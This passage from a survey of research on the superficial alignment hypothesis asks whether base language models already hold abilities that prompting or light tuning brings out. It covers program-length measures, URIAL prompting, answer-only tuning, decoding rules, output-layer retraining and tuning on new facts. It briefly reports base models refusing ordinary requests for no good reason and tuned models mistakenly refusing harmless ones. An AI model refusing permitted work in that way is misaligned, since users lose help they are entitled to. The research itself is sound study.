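A task must be complex without the model to count, which rules out converting metres to zorbs. One line of code does the conversion, so C(T_δ) is tiny, and learning it from ten examples is no evidence of a model's latent abilities. The digit operations Qu used to test combined skills are also too simple. Both fit in a line or two of Python, a few hundred bits, so a quick gain from tuning on them could not count as evidence for the hypothesis. School mathematics, translation and following varied instructions are far better tests.

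### Three ways to build a short program

Nobody can compute task complexity exactly. It extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which provably can't be calculated in general. But the length of any working program is an upper limit, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that adapt a model to a task. They counted the size of the Python script and any data or weights it needs, but not standard Python libraries.

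They built the programs in three ways, which correspond to three arguments that people had made for the hypothesis.

- **Data.** The program contains some training examples, tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. To save space, it stores the examples in compressed form with the help of the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token it gives a 50% chance costs one bit and a token with a chance of one in a thousand costs about ten. Examples that look familiar to the model are therefore cheap to store.
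- **Parameters.** The program contains a set of extra weights, called an adapter, that modify the model. The team trained the adapters on the full training set in advance and stored them at 16 bits per number, or fewer in one variant.
- **Prompts.** The program leaves the weights alone and puts a compressed prompt in front of each question. The prompt contains a few solved examples, and in one version also an explanation of the task, a method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

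A thousand training examples, a small adapter and a good prompt can be compared directly because each can be expressed as a number of bits. Prompts gave the shortest programs and modest gains, tuning on a subset of the data did best at medium program lengths, and adapters did best when length hardly mattered.

Task complexity measures how little information has to be added to a model, so it counts the finished program but not the work of finding it. An adapter trained on 395,000 mathematics examples counts only as the few million bits in its weights. This can be much less than the amount of tuning data a developer needs in practice. The added information is more relevant than the amount of tuning data for judging whether an ability is latent.

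### Results on base models

The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion), all open models taken from the end of the first stage of their training. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; English-to-French translation; and IFEval, which gives the model a request with rules a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters.

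With an empty prompt, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. On translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

Most of those bits probably have nothing to do with mathematics or French. The script for the prompt-based programs takes up 3,704 bits before any prompt is added. If the 4,358-bit program is one of these, as its length suggests, the compressed prompt accounts for only about 650 bits, or 82 bytes. Then no weights changed, and 82 bytes is too little to teach a system to solve word problems if it doesn't already know how, so this is about as clear a case of latent ability as the definitions allow.

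Further gains required much longer programs. The same model reached 78.4% with a program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one ImageNet photograph. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as all the earlier gains, and even the team's longest programs did not improve much on 78.4%. Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance, and this result is consistent with that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis concerns how much performance a short program can produce, which need not be the maximum.

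On IFEval, the three models reached their best scores with programs a little over ten million bits long, or 1.25 megabytes. This fits slightly awkwardly with Zhou and colleagues' original hypothesis that tuning teaches format. IFEval tests little besides whether a model follows formatting rules, yet Olmo 3 7B needed more information for it than for mathematics. One possible reason is the training data, which the team had to make by having a tuned Olmo model write answers that obeyed the rules. The base models may not predict such answers easily, so storing them would take more bits.

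Even ten million bits is small next to FLAN's 246 million tokens of tuning data, which would come to 246 million bits at one bit per token, a low guess for text of that kind. FLAN's tuning data were tiny compared with its pretraining data, but large compared with what these newer base models needed to show abilities they already had. So the tuning data could have taught FLAN new abilities as well as elicited existing ones, and we can't tell from their size alone how much of each happened. Google's 2021 model may also have needed more help than a model from 2025.

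### Random and pretrained networks

The ability may come from the tuning data rather than from pretraining. To test this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to networks with random weights. An Olmo 3 7B with random weights scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained one scored 67.6%.

A claim of latent ability needs a control without pretraining. Here, a randomly initialized network trained on the same 395,000 mathematics examples hardly learned at all, so the examples alone aren't enough to teach school mathematics from scratch. The FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT papers have no such control, although running it on their smaller models would have taken little compute.

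On IFEval the gap was narrower, with 26.6% for the random network and 68.5% for the pretrained one. A random network can probably satisfy some of the rules without understanding them. For example, near-nonsense may well contain no commas, which satisfies a rule against using them. The control also doesn't show that all of the ability came from pretraining. A network may need pretraining to read the problems and still learn part of how to solve them from the tuning data, and the scores would be the same 1.1% and 67.6%.

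These upper limits can be loose. In one estimate, the pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. SmolLM3 has three billion parameters, or 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the program almost certainly contained a complete retrained copy of the model. Such a program could work without the original weights, so its score is no evidence of what they contain.

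The true complexity is probably much lower. The GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the same training run would reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. That program would still take a few megabytes, much more than the 545 bytes that did so well with the larger Olmo.

### After post-training

The experiment then tested the same models after post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. For the post-trained models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. Post-training had reduced the information needed to reach the model's best performance by a factor of at least 500 on GSM8K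 and 2,500 on IFEval.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues read this as a precise version of the idea that post-training brings out what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, but getting it takes a long program. Post-training builds that program into the weights, so a short prompt is enough. Instruction tuning seems to have done much the same for FLAN on factual questions, where the tuned model did about as well without examples as the base model did with them.

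Post-training also raised the best scores, though. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program the team tried brought the pretrained SmolLM3 near 82.8% on GSM8K, not even the one that could hold a whole retrained model. Either the team missed a better program, or SmolLM3 learned some mathematics after the pretrained checkpoint.

The second explanation is plausible, partly because the post-training data of both models included material from the two tests. SmolLM3's developers included synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and instructions with checkable rules like IFEval's. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the fall in program length. A model already trained on problems like GSM8K's needs no further information about what they look like. As a check, they plot the same curves for translation and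 for an inference dataset, but they don't state how much of the fall remains there.

Another difficulty with calling all of this post-training is that both models were trained on further text between the pretraining checkpoint and post-training, in a stage often called mid-training. SmolLM3's mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens, 40% as many as its 8 trillion of pretraining. Olmo 3 7B's used 150 billion, compared with 5.93 trillion in pretraining. Post-training used 37.5 billion unique tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for the Olmo 3 family, or 0.5% and 0.8% of the pretraining totals, well within the 2% in OpenAI's argument. But 45 billion tokens is still nearly twice what T0 received and about a seventh of the text on which OpenAI pretrained GPT-3.

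The largest gap in the evidence is that C(T_δ), the complexity of a task without any model, is unknown. Measuring it for school mathematics would mean finding the shortest self-contained program that solves the problems, and nobody knows how to look for one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore can't calculate I(T_δ ; θ), the information the model contains about the task. They assume that their tasks are complex, which is partly why they chose them. This is easy to accept for word problems and translation but less safe for IFEval, where a simple program could obey a rule such as "use only lowercase" without understanding the request. For very short programs, the measured length also depends heavily on what is counted. Switching to a different programming language is guaranteed to change every length by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be most of the total when the script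 alone accounts for 3,704 of 4,358 bits.

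## Instruction following without instruction training

A prompt of about 82 bytes, with no change to the model's weights, probably accounts for most of Olmo 3's score on school mathematics. Several teams have tested whether models can be made to follow instructions in general with as little intervention. They compared base models with tuned ones token by token, fine-tuned models on data that contained no instructions, and in one case replaced tuning with a few hand-written rules.

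### Which tokens tuning changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compares Meta's base model Llama-2-7B with the chat version Meta tuned from it. The researchers had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. For each token in those answers, they gave the base model the request and the preceding part of the answer, then checked where it ranked the chat model's choice.

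The base and chat models had the same first choice of token 77.7% of the time, and 92.2% of the chat model's tokens were among the base model's top three. The remaining tokens were mostly words that set the tone or layout of an answer ("Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember") or that begin a refusal. In one example, where the correct answer is the Chihuahua, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and most of the facts about its size. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed similarly few changes.

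The models differed most in the first few tokens. This fits GPT-3's response to the frog request, where it mistakenly began another writing exercise and the rest followed from that opening. The base Llama could produce a fluent answer by itself when given an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The".

The percentages make the models look more alike than they are. The base model always continued the chat model's text, so a wrong prediction never affected the ones after it. The chat model's answers averaged 247 words, so even 7.8% of the tokens is about 20 per answer, enough to turn a list of exam questions into a reply. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

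### A fixed prompt in place of tuning

The same team then tried to get assistant behaviour from base models by putting a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL before every request. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three example questions with answers, about sources of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. Each answer engages with its question in a friendly way, lists points where useful, and ends with a summary. The answer about torture explains the ethical problem and suggests what to do instead.

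GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the safety of their answers to 200 harmful ones. Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and no examples, and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above Meta's chat version (4.67) and close to GPT-4 (4.80). Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 to 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

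The style of the examples mattered a lot. Ordinary worked examples with correct answers raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18. URIAL's examples display some of the scored qualities, such as clarity and engagement, so part of the gain is the kind produced by imitating ChatGPT. But a 671-word prompt can't have taught the model the content of its answers to a thousand varied requests, and Llama-2-7B's factual accuracy also rose, from 3.14 to 4.16. Base models with URIAL were weak at coding and mathematics, and the team says tuning may still be necessary for those.

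### Where prompting falls short

The URIAL team ran its comparison on its own set of test requests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, an established test in which a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10. OpenAI also gave them access to the base version of GPT-4.

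| Model | First reply, base with URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, base with URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned models only on first replies, and only for two models that the original study had also tested. On second replies the tuned models always scored higher, usually by a wide margin. Part of this gap comes from a flaw in the prompt, whose examples all stop after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second replies rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its tuned version's 7.73.

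They also found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. The original team always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies, against 7.00 with URIAL. The usual MT-Bench settings draw tokens more randomly for some topics, which can select unlikely tokens that derail a base model. The tuned version did about equally well under all the settings they tried. Much of what looks like inability in a base model therefore comes from how the tokens are drawn, and changing the settings elicits ability that was already there.

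Adding examples to the prompt stopped improving first replies after 10 to 30 examples. Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting with tuning on the same examples. For Mistral, the two performed almost identically up to 50 examples, after which tuning kept improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up.

Tuning also improved second replies, while adding more of the same examples to the prompt made them worse. The tuning examples had only one exchange each, so they can hardly have taught the model to handle follow-up questions. More likely, the base model could already do it, and tuning brought this out better than a prompt could. So the weaker results from prompting aren't by themselves evidence that tuning adds ability. The companies' own tuned models are harder to judge because they had far more training, some of it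 with human feedback.

### Tuning on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues replaced each request in LIMA's examples with an empty string, then tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model, on the answers alone. This teaches a model what good answers look like in general, but not which answer belongs to which request.

"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" compares each model with a version of the same base model tuned on the full LIMA examples, both instructions and answers. It uses AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges pairs of answers, and the score corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The models tuned only on the answers won about 43% of the time. The table also includes two other experiments, one with a single kind of task and one with hand-written rules.

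| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuned on answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Tuned on school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no tuning | 24.4% | not reported |

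A further test suggests why training on answers alone is enough. Hewitt and colleagues paired up requests and checked whether a model, given one request, assigned a higher probability to its answer than to the other request's answer. The base Llama did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to requests as well as the tuned one, but it gave more probability to text that wasn't an answer.

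This is the reweighting described earlier, applied to a whole class of outputs. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4%, answers to other questions 0.1%, and everything else 99.5%. If tuning multiplies the weight of anything that looks like an answer by 1,000, the weights become 400, 100 and 99.5, and the right answer's probability rises to 67%. The tuning raised the weights of right and wrong answers by the same factor, so the preference for the right one came from the base model.

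The training answers might still have revealed the requests, since some begin by restating the question. GPT-4 found 99 such answers among the 1,030 examples and rewrote them, and OLMo's win rate hardly changed (43.3%). The labels marking the user's and the assistant's turns might also have hinted at how to respond. Replacing them with the letters A and B lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) found much the same in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, using newer base models and three different sets of answers. Human raters judged 90% of the responses from the answer-only Gemma-2-9B acceptable, and 84% for the 2-billion-parameter version. Against their instruction-tuned counterparts, the larger model had a win rate of 40% and the smaller one 37.6%.

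The researchers also mixed in refusals that explained why the assistant would not help, but left out the harmful requests that had prompted them. The tuned models then refused new harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on both the requests and the refusals, and were about equally likely to refuse harmless requests by mistake. Because the tuning data didn't show which requests were harmful, the models must have learned in pretraining to connect, say, a refusal about violence with a request for violence.

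Training on requests paired with answers does improve instruction following over training on answers alone. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after answer-only training and 77% after instruction tuning. When asked for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons, the answer-only model put the keywords first and used commas, while the instruction-tuned model got both details right.

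Neither kind of tuning made the models more accurate overall. The untuned Llama averaged 59.9% across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56.2% for the instruction-tuned version and 54.1% for the answer-only version.

Leaving the requests out of a prompt's examples also works. An and colleagues removed them from URIAL's examples and got similar scores, and Zhao and colleagues found the same. But when Zhao and colleagues paired each answer with the wrong request, Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below the 6.52 it got with no examples. With six mismatched examples, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 2.13. So the examples don't need to show which request each answer belongs to, but wrong pairings lower a base model's score.

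### One kind of task, or three rules

Answer-only tuning still gives a model a wide range of good answers to imitate. Hewitt and colleagues next tuned the models on a single kind of task, whose examples do little to show how to answer most requests. A model tuned only on poems still replied in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names, saying that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers. The model tuned on mathematics gave normal answers to most requests, but often ended them with the four hash marks and a number that close every solution in its training data.

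Training on chess games was the exception, as almost every output from that model was a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves. Another possible reason is that the other four datasets pair a question, request or title with something that fulfils it, while the chess data pair two player ratings with a list of moves. Even the narrow datasets that worked therefore provided a sort of instruction tuning, with very little variety.

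The last experiment involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote rules that give each possible next token w a score r(w), and combined them with the base model's probabilities:

p(w) = p_base(w) × exp(r(w)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, so a score of r multiplies a token's weight by exp(r). There are three rules:

- **Stop sooner.** The token that ends the answer gets a score of 15 × (length so far)/250. This multiplies its weight by about 20 after 50 tokens and by about 400 after 100.
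- **Shift 15 tokens.** The word "I" gets −5, which divides its weight by about 150, and "should" gets −6. The base model tended to use such words to refuse requests for no good reason. The exclamation mark and some formatting tokens get +1, which multiplies their weight by 2.7.
- **Avoid repetition.** Any token that has already appeared gets −1.5, which cuts its weight to less than a quarter.

With these rules, the base Llama won 24.4% of its comparisons, ten times its usual rate and about as many as the best single-task model. Dropping any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%. In log-odds, where an even match is zero, the rules closed about 70% of the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, and answer-only tuning closed 93%.

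The rules do not depend on what a request means, so any connection between the request and the answer must come from the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite both URIAL and these rules as examples of adapting a model without changing its weights. But winning a quarter of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a thousand examples is not a high standard. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers without picking the best, and they consider only one really good. When asked how the states got their names, the model with these rules described the country's size and population but not the names.

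### What tuned models take from instructions

Two studies of models from the T0 period suggest that instruction tuning often didn't make them attend closely to what an instruction says. We would expect it to do so if base models could already follow instructions.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested several models, including T0 and GPT-3, on natural language inference using more than 30 prompt wordings. Some were proper instructions, such as asking whether the passage justifies the statement. Others were misleading, such as asking whether the text is sports news, or irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long. The models usually also got 4 to 256 solved examples. They learned as fast from the irrelevant wordings as from the proper ones. They did much worse when the passage and statement were joined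 with no extra words, so they were not ignoring the added text altogether.

Without any solved examples, T0++, the version of T0 with the most tuning data, was the only model to do reliably better with proper instructions than with every other type. Even so, it scored 78% on RTE both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked whether the text was grammatically correct. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored 52.7%.

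The permitted answers mattered more than the instruction. T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". It seems to have treated two pieces of text and a yes-or-no choice as a cue to judge whether one text follows from the other. Making that judgment could still be a latent ability, since no version of T0 had inference in its tuning data, but it isn't the ability to follow an instruction.

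Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions used to tune the 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, a T5 model tuned on the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. For classification tasks, they cut each task description down to the list of permitted answers, and for the other tasks they deleted it. The models did almost as well as those tuned on the full descriptions. Replacing the worked example in the prompt with an incorrect one also made little difference, as long as the model trained on no more than 50 items per task.

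Much of the gain came from learning the form of the answer. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. After tuning on one example per task, 97% were, and accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as picking a permitted label at random (42.6%). With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%.

This affects some comparisons more than others. On the same collection, Tk-Instruct scored 44.3% on classification and T0 34.0%, but T0 often wrote something that wasn't a permitted label. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 scored 51.3% and Tk-Instruct 47.1%. Part of Tk-Instruct's lead over other models on its own collection may therefore come from producing permitted labels more often. The inference results in the FLAN and T0 papers are less affected, because the models had to choose among the permitted answers.

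Kung and Peng's result seems to conflict with FLAN's ablation, where tuning without instructions left the model slightly worse than its base, but the two experiments removed different things. Kung and Peng's stripped-down prompts still contained two worked examples and, where there was one, a list of labels, which identified the task. They also used the same format in tuning and testing. The FLAN model had no such clues in tuning and then received instructions for the first time in the test. In both cases, the model did well when the prompt identified the task, whether or not it did so in a sentence.

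It is less obvious why removing the requests hurt FLAN but not the answer-only models. One likely reason is that FLAN's tuning answers were often a single word or label, and a model can learn little from them about how to respond to a new request, while LIMA's were full replies on many subjects. The base models and tests also differed. AlpacaEval compares whole answers, while FLAN's inference tests count correct labels.

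Newer tuned models depend more on the content of the instruction. When Kung and Peng gave Alpaca the stripped-down descriptions at test time, its score on tasks that require writing an answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Alpaca had trained on varied requests, so it got more information from their wording than T0 got from the wording of academic tasks. Kung and Peng note that they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions.

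### Assistant text in later pretraining data

Most of the base models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, while GPT-3 dates from 2020. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online since its release, and some developers now deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. A base model trained on such text has in effect had some instruction tuning, so its ability to follow instructions from a short prompt would be poor evidence about what GPT-3 could do.

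A small share of the pretraining text could be enough. Pretraining corpora now exceed 10 trillion tokens, and a thousandth of that is 10 billion tokens, about 40 times as many as Google used to tune FLAN.

Hewitt and colleagues could not be sure that Meta kept instruction data out of Llama 2's pretraining, so they repeated their tests on OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include any. The results were similar. Deliberately included instruction data therefore can't explain OLMo's results, but its developers may have collected some by accident, and the experiment doesn't measure how much instruction data either model was pretrained on.

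Newer models are more likely to have seen assistant text in their pretraining data. With URIAL, first replies on MT-Bench scored 5.75 for Llama-2-7B, 6.84 for Llama-3-8B and 6.95 for Llama-3.1-8B. Such text would produce that trend, but so would more and better text of other kinds. An and colleagues' results all come from this later generation of models, so they add less to the case about GPT-3 than one would expect from the number of models tested.

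The best evidence about GPT-3 is the prefix that closed 40% of its gap with InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before any chat assistant's output could have reached the web in quantity. There is also an informal example on the forum LessWrong. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked how fine-tuning gives GPT-3 the new ability to follow instructions. Another user, Jozdien, replied that the ability isn't new, and showed base GPT-3 answering a request laid out as a question followed by a space for the answer. The model then began to repeat itself and make up further questions, two of the faults that Hewitt and colleagues' rules correct.

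GPT-3 could have learned this from question-and-answer pages on the web, as Sanh and colleagues suspected and An and colleagues also suggest. So some ability to follow instructions doesn't depend on ChatGPT's transcripts. It is still unclear how much of the 43% win rate a model of GPT-3's generation would achieve. Repeating the answer-only tuning on a base model trained only on text from before 2021 would test this directly.

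## Where fine-tuning adds ability

Most of the evidence from short prompts and answer-only tuning comes from general requests, where style matters a lot. The evidence against the view that the untuned model already had the ability comes mainly from tasks with right answers, such as mathematics, programming and factual questions.

### Scores that keep rising with more examples

If pretraining has already taught a model nearly everything, a few hundred tuning examples should bring its score close to the maximum. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on samples ranging from 100 examples to the full dataset. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, following checkable instructions (IFEval), and "multihop" questions, which require one fact to find another.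 One such question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, so the model must first identify her as Shirley Temple.

Accuracy followed a power law on every task:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of tuning examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Increasing D tenfold multiplies P by 10^(1/b), so the curve is flatter when b is larger. The scores in the table are points on the fitted curves for Llama-3-8B.

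| Task (size of full tuning set) | a | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (7,500) | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36 | 48 | 62 |
| Multihop questions (2,700) | 11.54 | 7.77 | 21 | 28 | 32 |
| Checkable instructions, tuned on similar requests (5,000) | 31.06 | 11.90 | 46 | 56 | 64 |
| Checkable instructions, tuned on general requests (15,000) | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38 | 43 | 49 |
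| Programming (10,000) | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33 | 36 | 40 |

The curves are approximate. With 1,000 examples, the model scored 46.5% on mathematics, close to the curve, and 36% on multihop questions, well above it. Still, the mathematics score rises by about three-quarters between 100 and 7,500 examples, which is evidence against the idea that a small set is enough. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 rises from about 53% to 86% over the same range. The same trend appeared on GSM1k, a separate private test, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the result. Every fitted exponent is far below one, so each extra example adds less than the one before, although Raghavendra and colleagues describe the larger models as improving at an increasing rate.

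The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on mathematics after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, about a third of its score after tuning on 1,000 mathematics problems.

Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. The later examples therefore improved something other than format. But the test scored only one answer per question, so the drop in reasoning mistakes could reflect more reliable use of an ability the model already had. For example, a model that goes from reasoning correctly in one attempt out of ten to six out of ten will also make fewer reasoning mistakes.

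Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program need not reach the best possible score, but this changes the claim. Zhou and colleagues had written that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model well, and these curves are evidence against that for mathematics. The new claim sets no cutoff for a "short" program or a "high" score, so a slowly rising curve cannot refute it.

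The restated version still has some content, because the training data behind the whole mathematics curve contain little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 395,000 mathematics examples compress to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits each. Even at ten times that rate, the 7,500 problems would come to less than a megabyte, and a randomly initialised network learned almost nothing from the full 395,000. So pretraining must supply most of what the model needs. A megabyte could still teach a model to combine skills it already has, which is the sort of ability that Qu's digit experiment had to add.

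### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from deeper changes. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer, the output layer, converts that list into a score for each possible next token. The team froze the inner layers of base models and trained only a change to the output layer, to match the token probabilities of the tuned version released by the same company. They call whatever this recovers "superficial knowledge", because the inner layers, which relate the tokens to one another, stay as they were.

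The table shows percentages on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, the questions that invite popular myths as answers. "New output" means the base model with the retrained output layer.

| Base model | Maths: base | Maths: new output | Maths: fully tuned | Truthful: base | Truthful: new output | Truthful: fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 34 | 66 | 68 |
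| Llama-2, 13 billion | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 33 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 40 | 65 | 74 |

The new output layer recovered between two-thirds and nearly all of the gain in truthfulness, but only a quarter to three-fifths of the gain in mathematics. On requests for harmful content, it did as well as full tuning for the Llama-2 and Qwen models. The base Llama-2-7B gave the most harmful kind of answer 66% of the time, and neither altered version ever did. Mistral's rate fell from 92% to 12% with the new output layer and to 6% with full tuning.

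In one of the mathematics problems, the model must find the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied correctly to get $204, $160 and $330, but added these up to $894 instead of the correct $694, which the fully tuned model got. Changing the opening words was therefore enough to bring out the right method, though the model still made an error in the addition.

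The team also used the 7-billion-parameter pair to learn an adjustment to output scores. Applying it to the 13-billion-parameter base model raised that model's mathematics score from 6.6% to 16.8%. The adjustment is unlikely to have taught the larger model any arithmetic, so at least this part of the gain seems to come from ability the model already had.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single linear layer can read out. They ran the same method on Olmo 3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy on mathematics. Their objection is a good answer to the claim that mathematics needs more than superficial knowledge. A prompt can change how the inner layers work through a problem, which a new output layer cannot do, so a failure of the output layer doesn't show that the ability is missing.

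Their reply does not settle what happened in Llama 2. Chen and colleagues also tried the URIAL prompt on the same problems, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model only to 4.9% and the 13-billion one to 17.7%. Both gains were smaller than those from the output layer. The rest of the gain in mathematics could come from an ability that is hard to elicit or from one that Meta's tuning added.

### Facts missing from pretraining

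A fact that appears nowhere in the pretraining text cannot be latent in the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when tuning data contain such facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and a large set of short factual questions. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and from each prompt they drew the most probable answer and 16 random ones. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true for 36% of the questions.

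The team then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8% with a set that was half unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% with a set that was all unknown. With the all-unknown set, its accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably known fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

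A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned to answer. Learning a new fact hurt the model slightly more than learning to state a known one helped it. The effect was weaker on kinds of question that were absent from the tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer without grounds. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding, that newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

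Much of the harm was avoidable. Removing the unknown facts from the fine-tuning data left peak accuracy unchanged. Replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know" produced a model that answered 59% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Longer training did not lower that accuracy.

For knowledge of facts, this study mostly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. Gekhman and colleagues do not accept its claim about style and format, because the choice of facts also mattered. Tuning on facts that the base model got right only some of the time brought its accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after tuning on facts it always got right. This gain is still elicitation, but it is more than a change of format. The study tested only one model, on short questions, because checking 170 answers for each of tens of thousands of questions took a lot of computation.

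Fine-tuning can add facts when it trains on them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. The base model correctly answered 8% of direct questions about them, and after tuning on those same questions it answered 65%. It scored only 37% on questions that required it to use the new facts in a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023.

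Training on such questions greatly improved accuracy. When the prompt stated the event, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly. Tuning on LIMA's examples raised this to 48%, and tuning instead on 2,700 older questions, a third of them multihop, raised it to 71%. The older questions contained none of the new facts, so this tuning had made the model better at using a fact it had just read. However, the model tuned on older questions answered 32% of the direct questions correctly before seeing any of the events, so some of those questions may have been guessable.

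### Giving the base model many tries

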